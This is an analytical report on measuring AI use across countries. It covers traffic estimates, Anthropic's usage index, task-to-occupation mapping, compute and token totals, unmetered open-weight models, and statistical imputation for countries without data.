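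An AI company's records of its own service are nearly complete, but they count accounts rather than people. A family that shares one subscription counts once, and someone with separate work and private accounts counts twice. Interfaces that let a business's software send requests directly to the model cause a larger problem. If an Irish travel company uses Claude in a help desk for customers in Kenya, Anthropic's records will show an Irish business.

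### Locating people by internet address

Traffic firms and AI companies infer a user's country from the device's internet address. Operators hold addresses in blocks, and commercial databases list the country where each block is in use. The method fails when traffic passes through another country. People who use a virtual private network (VPN) often route their traffic this way deliberately, and a multinational company may send every office's traffic through its headquarters.

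Of the million Claude conversations that Anthropic sampled in February 2026, only 2,340 had no location, according to *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. VPN use may still be common, because a user in China who connects through Singapore is recorded as being in Singapore.

Another 181,586 conversations, or 18 percent, have no published country. Fan and Nguyen attribute them to countries with fewer than 200 conversations each, but that would require more than 900 such countries. Whatever the reason, a country that produced an unusually large number of these conversations will seem to use Claude less than it does.

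Location errors distort estimates most in small economies. If 10,000 outsiders connect to AI services through Andorra, which has about 80,000 internet users, they add about 12 percentage points to the measured share of its internet users who use AI. The same 10,000 would add about a hundredth of a point in Germany.

### The World Bank's traffic estimates

*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), the latest edition of the World Bank's traffic study, uses Semrush's monthly figures for the 60 most visited generative AI websites up to May 2025. The World Bank still relied on that extract a year later, when the *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) listed it among the data behind the bank's flagship report.

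Liu and colleagues split ChatGPT visits per internet user into adoption (the share of internet users who use ChatGPT) and intensity (visits per ChatGPT user):

| Countries, April 2025 | Share using ChatGPT | Monthly visits per user | Monthly visits per internet user |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 24.3% | 8.0 | 1.95 |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% | 7.8 | 0.45 |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% | 8.2 | 0.38 |
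| Low-income | 0.7% | 12.4 | 0.08 |

Nearly all the gap between rich and poor countries is in adoption. The few users in low-income countries visit more often than users elsewhere, and Liu and colleagues suggest they are unusually motivated or ask questions for others. If several people share each computer, the table also understates adoption there. Even if sharing explained all the extra visits, adoption would rise only to about 1 percent, still 23 times lower than in rich countries.

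The size of the gap also depends on how the figures are averaged. In this table, internet users in high-income countries visit ChatGPT about 23 times as often as those in low-income countries. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a web page that cites the same study, gives a ratio of nearly 50 for the following month. Use is unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so the two calculations probably weight or group countries differently.

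Very small economies rank near the top by visits per internet user. Singapore, Luxembourg, Malta and Lithuania lead, with Andorra eighth and Iceland ninth. High use is plausible because all are fairly rich and well connected, but the exact figures are open to doubt. The share of Andorra's internet users on ChatGPT rose from 7.9 to 32.8 percent in a year, while the global share rose by about a third. The OECD team that built a similar measure from Similarweb, a competitor of Semrush, left out Luxembourg, Malta, Lithuania and Iceland for lack of data. Liu and colleagues warn that VPNs distort the figures for small and offshore economies.

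Singapore's figure is doubtful too. Semrush's estimate of 4.4 million monthly ChatGPT users in April 2025 would be over 70 percent of the population. The OECD team's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, which uses Similarweb data, estimates that 36 percent of the population used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in January 2025 and 63 percent did a year later. Semrush's figure for ChatGPT alone is thus higher than Similarweb's for all three chatbots nine months later. Semrush may count some people more than once if they use several devices, or include traffic that companies route through Singapore from elsewhere in Asia.

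Traffic estimates for China are far too low. Semrush found 188 million visits from China to the chatbots on its list in April 2025. If both that figure and the official count of 515 million users that June were right, the average user would visit a chatbot website only about once every three months. The estimates are low because Semrush captures little of the traffic that comes from Baidu, China's main search engine, and because many people use chatbots in apps, which website traffic doesn't include.

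Elsewhere the checks are more encouraging but not very strict. The OECD team's estimates have a correlation of 0.63 with Eurostat's survey, which leaves about 60 percent of the variation between countries unexplained. Their correlation with Microsoft's figures is higher, at 0.78, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Microsoft also starts from visits to chatbot websites and adjusts them with web-traffic data, so the two sets of estimates may share errors.

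### The Anthropic AI Usage Index

Anthropic publishes a measure of Claude use for more than 100 countries, the Anthropic AI Usage Index:

index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a country with an index of 1 uses Claude as much as its population would predict. In February 2026, Australia accounted for 1.6 percent of use and had an index of 4.1, according to Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026). These figures imply that Anthropic puts Australia's share of working-age people at about 0.4 percent.

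That is slightly too high if "the world" includes everyone. Australia has about 18 million people aged 15 to 64, out of more than 5 billion, or roughly 0.34 percent. Anthropic may be leaving out countries where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China, which would bring the share to about 0.4 percent. Leaving them out would lower Australia's index from about 4.7 to 4.1, but it wouldn't affect the ranking, since every country's index would change by the same proportion.

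Figures for parts of a country rest on much less data. Australia accounts for 1.6 percent of a million conversations, or about 16,000, and the Northern Territory accounts for 0.1 percent of those, or about 16. Random sampling alone gives a count that small an error of about 25 percent. Internet addresses also identify a person's country more reliably than their location within it. The territory's index of 0.12, measured against the Australian average, therefore shows that use is low but does not reliably measure how low.

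### Three quantities in one number

The index compares the number of conversations per working-age person in a country with the number worldwide. Three things determine that number, as these invented countries show:

| Country | AI users per 100 people | Share of AI users who use Claude | Conversations per Claude user | Conversations per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5% | 10 | 20 |
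| B | 20 | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 5% | 20 | 20 |

All three would have the same index, although A has twice as many AI users as the others, B has a stronger preference for Claude, and C has fewer Claude users who each use it more. A one-line question and a long coding session also each count as one conversation.

Claude's popularity varies a lot between countries. According to Liu and colleagues, Claude received 2.8 percent of Japan's visits to the 60 AI websites in May 2025, compared with 2.2 percent in the United States and 1.0 percent in Brazil. If Japan and Brazil had the same AI traffic per head, Japan would still have almost three times as many visits to Claude per head. A monitor could adjust for this by dividing the index by Claude's share of traffic in each country, but the result would be little more than the traffic estimate, with all its errors.

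Anthropic's index of Claude use was 0.27 for India and 0.36 for Indonesia in August 2025. A similar index for ChatGPT, calculated from Liu and colleagues' visit counts for April 2025 with China left out, is about 0.37 for India and 0.60 for Indonesia. Treating the Claude index as a measure of overall AI use would therefore overstate how far these poorer countries lag.

Australia's position shows how quickly the index can move. It ranked third in August 2025, seventh in February 2026 and first by July 2026, when its use was more than six times what its population would predict (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*). A rise in the index from 4.1 to 6 implies that Australia's share of all Claude use rose from 1.6 percent to about 2.3 percent. AI use as a whole is unlikely to have grown that much faster in Australia than elsewhere within a few months, so Claude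 probably gained users from its rivals there.

Anthropic also changed its method, from sampling a single week for each edition of the index to drawing on conversations from every day in the June 2026 edition (Anthropic 2026). A single week can be misleading if it falls during a vacation. The 2025 sample covered August 4 to 11, when schools and universities were on vacation in the northern hemisphere but teaching in Australia and New Zealand. The February 2026 sample fell during the Australian university vacation. Coursework is only 7 percent of Australian use, so student calendars can't explain much of the change, but many workers in the northern hemisphere also take time off in August.

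### Why the rankings disagree

Anthropic and Microsoft rank the leading countries very differently. The Microsoft ranks here are from its table for the first half of 2025.

| Country | Anthropic index, August 2025 | Microsoft's AI User Share |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1st | 12th |
| Singapore | 2nd | 2nd |
| Australia | 3rd | 11th |
| New Zealand | 4th | 7th |
| South Korea | 5th | 25th |

The two sources are more consistent than the table suggests, since all five countries are in the top 25 of Microsoft's 147 economies. Both measures separate high-use countries from low-use ones, but rich countries can differ in rank because of tiny differences in the estimates. For example, Denmark, Germany and Poland are within 0.2 percentage points of one another in Microsoft's table.

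South Korea's 20-place gap is harder to dismiss. A country would rank much higher on Anthropic's index than on Microsoft's if it had a moderate number of AI users, many of them programmers who use Claude heavily. ChatGPT's website traffic, like Microsoft's index, puts South Korea close to the United States. In April 2025, the site received about 2.2 visits per person from each country.

So the disagreement is less about South Korea than about the countries Microsoft ranks above it. Many of these are European, and the seven-country worker survey already cast doubt on the European ranks. Anthropic's index, which ranked the United States fifth in February 2026, fits that survey better, although an American product may be more popular at home.

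Neither ranking is correct for AI use in general. To estimate how many people could encounter chatbot errors, a monitor needs to know adoption across all products, which is closer to what Microsoft tries to estimate. Anthropic's figures are more useful for studying harm specific to Claude, if that harm grows with the number of conversations.

### From conversations to occupations and sectors

Anthropic also reports what people use Claude for. Its software compares each conversation with the thousands of work tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and picks the closest match. For example, a request to fix a program matches the task of modifying software to correct errors. That task made up 6 percent of use in November 2025 (Anthropic 2026). O*NET links each task to an occupation, so Anthropic can convert the task counts into counts by occupation.

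The usual method for estimating use by sector divides each occupation's conversations among sectors according to where its workers are employed. If 1,000 conversations match accounting tasks, and 30 percent of accountants work in accounting firms, 10 percent in manufacturing and 5 percent in hospitals, the method assigns 300 conversations to accounting firms, 100 to manufacturing and 50 to hospitals. It assumes that accountants in hospitals use Claude as much as those in accounting firms, so it doesn't distinguish hospitals that ban chatbots from those that encourage them.

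The match also depends on the topic of a conversation, not the job of the person who started it. Only 46 percent of Australian conversations were for work. A patient's question about whether two drugs interact may match a health care task, although no health worker is involved. In November 2025, 15 percent of conversations matched education and library work, but Anthropic explains that most of these were help with coursework and review or with preparing teaching materials. Treating that figure as use by teachers would therefore count many students as teachers.

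Fan and Nguyen used these data to estimate how much working time AI saves and which occupations gain from it. Of the original million conversations for February 2026, 801,151 came from the 117 countries for which Anthropic publishes tasks. Of these, 235,696 had no task in the country data, mostly because, to protect privacy, Anthropic hides tasks with very few conversations in a country. That left 565,455 conversations.

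Fan and Nguyen assume that the missing conversations resemble the rest. But those conversations are hidden because their tasks are rare in that country, so use there looks narrower than it is. For example, a country might have 400 conversations, with 100 spread evenly over four coding tasks and 300 spread evenly over a hundred other tasks. If Anthropic hid every task with fewer than ten conversations, the country would seem to use Claude only for coding, even though coding made up a quarter of its use.

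This affects one of the paper's main findings, that in developing countries nearly all the benefits go to a small group of professionals. The paper's index of concentration is 0 when time savings are spread across occupations in proportion to employment, and approaches 1 when they all go to the best-paid. It is 0.49 for the United States and 0.98 for Tanzania. In 20 of the 81 countries with data for all three periods, every conversation mapped to a single occupational group, which is what heavy suppression would produce. Use in poorer countries may well be more concentrated, but the data probably exaggerate the difference.

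Converting between occupational classifications creates another artifact. The US system places laboratory technicians and computer support staff in broader professional groups, so when Fan and Nguyen convert its categories to the international ones, technicians, who are about 17 percent of US workers, end up with no recorded AI use.

To estimate the total time saved by all AI products, Fan and Nguyen first need the number of Claude conversations, which Anthropic doesn't publish. They start from an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly users, assume that half are active on any day and that each has three conversations, and get about 200 million a week. Then they assume that Claude has a quarter of the market:

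200 million ÷ 0.25 = 800 million conversations a week

Valuing the time saved at local wages gives $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP in the 86 countries with wage data. Other plausible values for the two inputs give estimates from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

Even that range may be too narrow. The 25 percent figure reflects Claude's strength among businesses and programmers, while the conversations come from the consumer product, which has only 3 to 4 percent of chatbot web traffic. Using 3.5 percent would raise the estimate to about $19 trillion, nearly a quarter of those countries' GDP. That is implausible, which suggests that conversations on other chatbots save much less time than those on Claude. The 200 million figure may also be too high, since Claude's website had about 288 million visits in all of February 2026. Unless people used the app heavily, each visit would have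 to include nearly three conversations.

These inputs affect comparisons between countries, because the same 25 percent applies everywhere. Where Claude is unusually popular, the method overstates the value of AI. Fan and Nguyen note that the inputs don't affect how the benefits divide among occupations.

### What companies choose to publish

OpenAI has much larger records than Anthropic but has published less detail by country. Its 2025 study of ChatGPT users grouped countries by income instead of listing a figure for each, and found faster growth in lower-income countries. Liu and colleagues' traffic data show traffic growing fastest in the poorest countries, but lower-middle-income countries falling further behind rich ones. Part of the difference may come from apps, which OpenAI's records include and website estimates mostly leave out.

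The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines, except the smallest, to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Services with 45 million or more can face stricter rules. OpenAI's reported figure for ChatGPT's search feature rose from about 41 million in the six months ending March 2025 to about 120 million in the six months ending September 2025. Some of that rise may have come from ChatGPT searching the web more often rather than from new users.

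The 120 million is also hard to reconcile with Eurostat's 33 percent, which comes to about 110 million users of any generative AI. OpenAI's count includes teenagers under 16 and may count some people twice, for instance if they use ChatGPT on two devices without signing in. Eurostat's survey may also miss users, as its low figure for Italy suggests. The law requires only an EU total, so it doesn't help a monitor who needs a figure for Portugal.

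Most other disclosure is voluntary, and companies have commercial reasons to publish some figures and not others. Anthropic released its detailed study of Australia just after signing an agreement with the Australian government, as it prepared to open an office in Sydney. Anthropic's country figures cover its consumer product but not its business interface. In August 2025, handing whole tasks to Claude made up 77 percent of use on the business interface, compared with about half on the consumer product. The use with the least human involvement is therefore the hardest to locate by country.

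Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the data and that their published analyses often answer the labs' own questions. Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies. The company collected the data and gave the groups only aggregate results, so they couldn't check the underlying records.

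## Compute, chips and tokens as measures of intensity

In October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that its Gemini app had a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year before. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, also reports that traffic through Google's business interface rose 40 percent in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At that pace the traffic would nearly quadruple in a year, whereas the app's user count grew 54 percent. User counts also don't include software that calls a model.

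User counts also hide large differences between companies. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their top speeds. About half of OpenAI's computing power, or compute, went to running models for roughly a billion users, or about one H100 equivalent for every 1,150 users.

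Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents, and most of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If 40 percent of its chips ran Claude for customers, the outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly users that Fan and Nguyen relied on gives one chip for every 40 people. That is 29 times as many chips per user as ChatGPT has. Claude's users surely do not use it 29 times as intensively, so many of those chips probably serve businesses whose software calls Claude.

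Compute could in principle measure all of this, because every answer takes up time on some chip, whoever or whatever asked for it.

### From chips to tokens

The conversion multiplies four factors:

tokens per hour = chips running × share answering users × utilization × tokens per chip-hour

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation by then if chips take one quarter to come online, and about 12 million if they take two.

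The share of compute used to answer users is the share that goes to inference, which means running finished models rather than developing new ones. OpenAI's figure of one half can serve as the low value. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a paper by the investment firm Activant Capital, gives the high value of two-thirds.

Utilization is the share of the chips' maximum output that they actually produce. China's industry ministry reports that the country's computing facilities ran at 71.4 percent in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). That suggests a high value of 70 percent. The low value of 35 percent is half of that and is an assumption, not a published figure.

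Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) supplies the last factor. It assumes that all 3.4 million Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI compute, run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). A chip answers a request in two stages. It first reads the whole input at once, limited by its calculating speed. It then writes the answer one token at a time, limited by memory speed, because it has to fetch the model's parameters and its stored notes on the conversation from memory for each token.

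Long inputs slow both stages. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips can generate 20 billion tokens a second. The rate falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, and to 500 million with 128,000, as in a long coding session. Dividing the highest and lowest rates by 8 million H100-equivalents gives the range in the table.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
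| Chips running (H100-equivalents) | 12 million | 16 million | 1.3 |
| Share answering users | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1.3 |
| Utilization | 35% | 70% | 2 |
| Output tokens per chip-hour | 225,000 | 9 million | 40 |
| Output tokens per day, worldwide | 11 trillion | 1,600 trillion | 142 |

Multiplying the four ranges gives a 142-fold range. But the four factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, and if their errors are independent, the usual way of combining them (adding the squares of their logarithms) gives about a 44-fold range. Almost all of that comes from the last factor, because nobody knows how long the world's requests are. A monitor who knew the exact number of chips, their purpose and their utilization would still face a 40-fold range.

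Compute is a better guide to tokens processed than to tokens written, because counting input tokens as well as output narrows the range. A request with 128,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens makes the chips process 129,000. Counted this way, the Blackwell chips process 180 billion tokens a second when requests are short and 65 billion when they are long, a factor of only 2.8. The overall range shrinks to tenfold, from 1.5 to 15 quadrillion (thousand trillion) tokens a day.

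Even the low end of that range, 1.5 quadrillion tokens a day, looks too high. The newsletter Exponential View, which Epoch AI cites, estimates that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day, which is less than a third as many. The estimate may miss some providers, and many of the chips counted as inference are probably used to select advertisements or generate video rather than process text.

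Many models are also bigger than Kimi K2.6, so each chip produces fewer tokens when running them. Kimi costs about as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. If the price difference between OpenAI's two models reflects the computing they need per token, model size is a fifth factor, with a 7.5-fold range, and it widens the tenfold range to about 75-fold.

Utilization is also ambiguous. In Epoch AI's simplified model, a rack of 72 chips reaches full output with about 870 simultaneous users making short requests. With 100 users, it runs all the time but produces about a sixth as many tokens per second. A ministry that counts racks switched on or rented out would record the rack as fully used in both cases. The 71.4 percent may therefore not be the right utilization figure for the formula.

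### Where the chips stand and where people read the answers

Even a perfect count of the tokens generated by one country's chips would not measure AI use in that country, because those chips can serve users overseas with little delay. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) acknowledges that its own map has this limitation, since cloud access lets people use a machine from another country.

The United States is the clearest case of a country whose share of AI compute far exceeds its share of AI use. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up there and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Microsoft's estimates imply about 70 million working-age users in the US out of a billion worldwide, or 7 percent. Even if American users each used five times as much AI as users elsewhere, they would account for only about 27 percent of use. Much of the remaining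 US compute trains models or serves people abroad.

Malaysia shows why data-center capacity is a poor measure of a country's AI use. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview from early 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that the country had added about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, or about 86 watts for each of its 35 million people. OpenAI had 1.9 watts for each of its users at the end of 2025. Much of Malaysia's capacity has nothing to do with AI, and a ministry that inferred AI use from the total would greatly overestimate it. Patel also named China's ByteDance as a top customer of several foreign cloud providers.

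Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), yet Chinese token totals are comparable to estimates for the whole world. Ownership understates the compute available to Chinese users because it excludes rented foreign machines. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures on Chinese systems as lower bounds. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

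Smuggling can also cause chips to be counted in the wrong country. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An estimate based on Malaysian records would include servers that had left the country.

### The token totals

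Providers count tokens directly, so token totals don't have to be estimated from chips. By May 2026 Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, or about 104 trillion a day, which Epoch AI thinks very likely includes input tokens. The October figure for Google's business interface comes to 46 trillion a day. According to Activant Capital, Amazon's cloud division served more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in its whole history until then, but this comparison doesn't show how many. None of these totals is broken down by country.

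OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. Xinhua reports that in the week to July 26, 2026, Chinese models processed more tokens there than American ones for the thirteenth week running, and that the five most used models were all Chinese. These figures are a poor guide to worldwide use, because large customers can buy directly from OpenAI and Anthropic, and developers who use a router are probably more inclined than most to shop around for cheap models. The totals are also based on where a model comes from, so a programmer in Texas who uses DeepSeek adds to the Chinese total.

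OpenRouter is more useful for showing what requests look like. Its average request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, which suggests that models wrote roughly an eighth of the tokens in a headline total.

China is unusual in having a national total for token consumption. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, put daily consumption at about 500 trillion tokens in June 2026, nearly four times the level of December 2025, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) had reported the same level in August. Jiang's *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* (2026) gives a figure of just over 140 trillion for March.

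Daily token consumption rose from around 130 trillion in December to 140 trillion in March, then more than tripled in the next three months. Use of agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, may have grown sharply that spring. Part of the jump may also reflect a change in what was counted, if companies or products were added to the total.

*China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (CGTN, 2026) gives a September forecast that China will consume 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026. The monthly figures imply that it had already consumed about 38 quadrillion by the end of June. If consumption then stayed at 500 trillion a day, the second half would add 92 quadrillion, bringing the year's total to 130. To match the forecast, average daily use in the second half would have to be about a third below that rate, so the forecast and the June figure probably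 count different things.

Chip data are only weak evidence against the March token figure. China's industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops of AI compute in June, where an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. That equals about 1.1 million H100s if the ministry counts operations on 8-bit numbers, or 2.2 million if it counts 16-bit ones. Given the ministry's utilization rate and the ranges above for the other factors, those chips could process between 270 and 2,000 trillion tokens a day. The June token figure falls inside that range and the March figure falls below it, but the same method also overestimated the world total.

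### One request, 300,000 tokens

A person asking a chatbot a question might type 100 tokens and get 400 back. If the same person asks an agent to fix a program, the agent might start with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code and work in 20 steps. At each step it reads everything so far, writes 500 tokens, and gets back 500 more, such as the result of a test. Over the 20 steps it reads 290,000 tokens and writes 10,000. The number of users hasn't changed, but the token count for one request has gone from 500 to 300,000.

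Most of those tokens are repeats. The task contains only 24,500 different tokens, and the agent reads the early ones up to 20 times. Providers usually save the results of earlier reading (caching), so repeats take much less computing. A total that counts cached text in full would be 12 times the number of different tokens. Two companies with identical customers could therefore publish very different totals, depending on how they count cached text.

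Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user may see none of it. A company that lengthens this reasoning will report more tokens even if the same people ask the same questions.

Heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of total token use. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, an average of about 700 million each. Their total was equal to 2 percent of the tokens Google was processing a month across all its products.

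Tokens don't compare well across models either. Each developer splits text differently, so the same page can produce different counts, and a large model uses far more computing per token than a small one. Prices give a rough idea of the difference in computing. The Chinese institute's report puts the average price of Chinese model services at 13.46 yuan on a standardized scale, against 117.8 yuan for typical foreign models released in 2026. If price even roughly follows computing cost, a Chinese token represents much less computing than an American one, which would help explain how China processes so many tokens with so few chips. Weighting tokens by price is also problematic, because the Chinese average has nearly doubled since the second half of 2025.

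Converting tokens into work is even less reliable. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a forum post, first assumed that AI needs 140 million tokens to do the equivalent of an eight-hour workday, then lowered the figure to about 10 million. For the same number of tokens, the first assumption gives about one-fourteenth as much work as the second. Estimates of how many agents could exist also depend heavily on assumptions. Epoch AI's upper bound is nearly two billion, but Stewart (2026) points out in *The Epoch Brief* that this holds only if agents run on cheap models.

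Token totals are most useful for tracking one company over time, if the company keeps the same definition and reports output, new input and cached input tokens separately. They are currently close to useless for comparing countries.

### Electricity, buildings and reporting rules

A company's data-center power capacity is a good guide to how many chips it has. OpenAI disclosed that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation, and divides the power by what each type of chip and its server draw. The result for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, which is narrower than the ranges in the token calculation. A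 separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million.

The main risk in using a power figure is mistaking what it includes. It may cover only the computing equipment or the whole site with its cooling, and Epoch AI allows for the whole-site figure to be 1.1 to 1.7 times the other. Figures for chips alone are lower still. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so dividing a site's total power by the rating of a single chip would give about twice the actual number of chips.

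A half-empty data center has the same capacity in gigawatts as a busy one. Only yearly electricity consumption, in gigawatt-hours, would show the difference, and even that can't be used to tell whether a chip is training a model or answering questions.

The number of data centers is a worse measure of AI intensity than computing capacity, because many data centers run no AI and those that do vary widely in capacity. The United States has 5,427 data centers, or 45 percent of the world's total, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, compared with 72 percent of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, though each counts as one data center.

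Regulators could get much better data than this. A 2024 EU rule requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, but not how much of it goes to AI. China is working on common standards for metering and billing tokens, according to Xinhua's *생산·유통·응용까지...작은 토큰으로 여는 거대한 AI 생태계* (2026). Guangdong province and the city of Hefei are among the places building platforms that match buyers with computing capacity under shared rules for metering and tracing. These efforts are commercial, but a common definition of a token would also remove one of the main obstacles to comparing totals.

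Elsewhere, a reporting rule would need to cover only a few firms. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. To measure use, regulators would have to ask these firms for chip-hours by purpose and by the customer's country. The figures would still miss end users outside the customer's country, such as the Kenyan customers of the Irish travel company's help desk.

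*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, examines ways to verify where chips are, mainly to combat smuggling. Verified locations would fix the Malaysian error in the customs data but would not show whose queries the chips process.

### Models that nobody meters

All the token totals come from companies that run models for other people, so they leave out tokens from open-weight models that users run on their own machines. A hosting company can count the tokens when it runs DeepSeek for a customer, but no one receives a record when a hospital runs the same model on its own server.

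Download counts are a poor measure of how intensively AI is used. The chief engineer of China's industry ministry announced in 2026 that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, Xinhua reports. That is more than one for every person alive, so they can't all represent new users. A firm with ten cloud servers that each fetch a fresh copy every morning makes 3,650 downloads a year, while a hospital that downloads the model once adds one, even if 5,000 staff use it every day. Many people also download a model, try it once and never use it again.

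Download counts can show changes in interest in a model. If one model's count on a website triples while the others stay flat, developers are probably turning to that model, as long as the website hasn't changed how it counts. Download counts don't measure how many people use a model or how much they use it.

Chip sales can at least set an upper limit on how many chips run open models privately. The five labs with the most compute used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates. That left 6 to 10 million H100-equivalents in operation elsewhere. Some of these run open-weight models, but they are also used by smaller AI developers and for video recommendations and image generation. If only 5 percent ran open models on their owners' private servers, the ranges above for utilization and total tokens per chip would give 70 to 670 trillion tokens a day.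 The upper end is more than Exponential View's estimate for all providers. The 5 percent is invented, and nobody has published a figure that would replace it.

The ceiling works better for individual countries, at least for large models. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes even in compressed form, while an ordinary laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory. Running it for many users takes specialized chips, so a country with almost none of them can't have much private use of models that size. The ceiling doesn't apply to small models, which run on ordinary computers and phones. Epoch AI's sales database leaves out those machines because it covers only dedicated AI chips from the largest makers.

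Small private models barely affect measures of intensity. If a million people each ran a model on a laptop for an hour a day at 20 tokens a second, they would produce 72 billion tokens a day, about a seven-thousandth of China's official total. Missing a million people would matter more in a count of users, and Microsoft's logs would miss any of them who use no other AI. A survey could find these people by asking about models they run themselves, but those who chose a private model to hide what they use it for may be the least likely to answer truthfully.

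## Filling in countries that have no data

Surveys, logs and token counts all depend on some record of AI use in a country, and many countries have none. Misra and colleagues had enough telemetry to estimate only 111 of the 147 economies in Microsoft's table separately. The other 36 economies, 29 of which are in sub-Saharan Africa, have about 1.1 billion people. A monitor who needs a figure for one of them has to impute it from data on other economies.

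### Ways to fill a blank

In regression imputation, the monitor uses the countries that have data to fit an equation predicting AI use from something known almost everywhere, usually income per head. It then applies the equation to the countries without data. In donor imputation, the monitor instead gives each of those countries the figure of a similar country (the donor), or the average of several. The result depends on whether similarity is judged by region, income or internet access.

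Both methods yield a single number that looks just like a measurement once it is in a spreadsheet. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling the blank several times with different plausible values. Their spread has to reflect both doubt about the equation and the scatter of real countries around it. The monitor repeats the whole analysis with each filled-in dataset, averages the results, and works out their uncertainty with a rule from the statistician Donald Rubin:

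total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

Here *m* is the number of times the monitor filled in the missing value, W is the average sampling variance of the separate analyses, and B is the variance between their results. The 1/*m* term adjusts for the small number of fillings.

Suppose a region has 100 million working-age people. Seventy million live in countries with data, where an estimated 10 percent use AI, with a standard error of 1 point. The other 30 million live in a country with no data, and the monitor draws five plausible rates for it: 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13 percent. The five regional estimates are 7.9, 8.5, 8.8, 9.4 and 10.9 percent, which average 9.1. The sampling variance W is 0.7² = 0.49, and the variance between the five estimates, B, is about 1.31. The total variance is therefore 0.49 + 1.2 × 1.31 = 2.06, and the standard error is 1.4 points. If the monitor had filled in 7 percent once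 and treated it as data, the estimate would still be 9.1 percent, but the reported standard error would be only 0.7 points.

Researchers sometimes treat imputed figures as data. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI User Share with income and occupations in 106 countries. Only 83 of the 141 countries in the study had their own estimate in Microsoft's 2025 table. Unless Microsoft has since gathered much more data, about two dozen of the 106 points are regional averages, many of them identical, so the comparison rests on fewer than 106 independent estimates.

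### Why the data are missing

Data are missing at random if countries without data use AI about as much as countries that have data and are similar in everything the monitor can observe. Despite the name, the gaps needn't be random. Poor countries can lack data far more often than rich ones, as long as the model includes income.

Data are missing not at random if AI use in countries without data still differs from that in other countries after adjusting for their observed characteristics. An equation fitted to the countries with data will then give wrong estimates for the rest, and the error can't be detected without the missing values.

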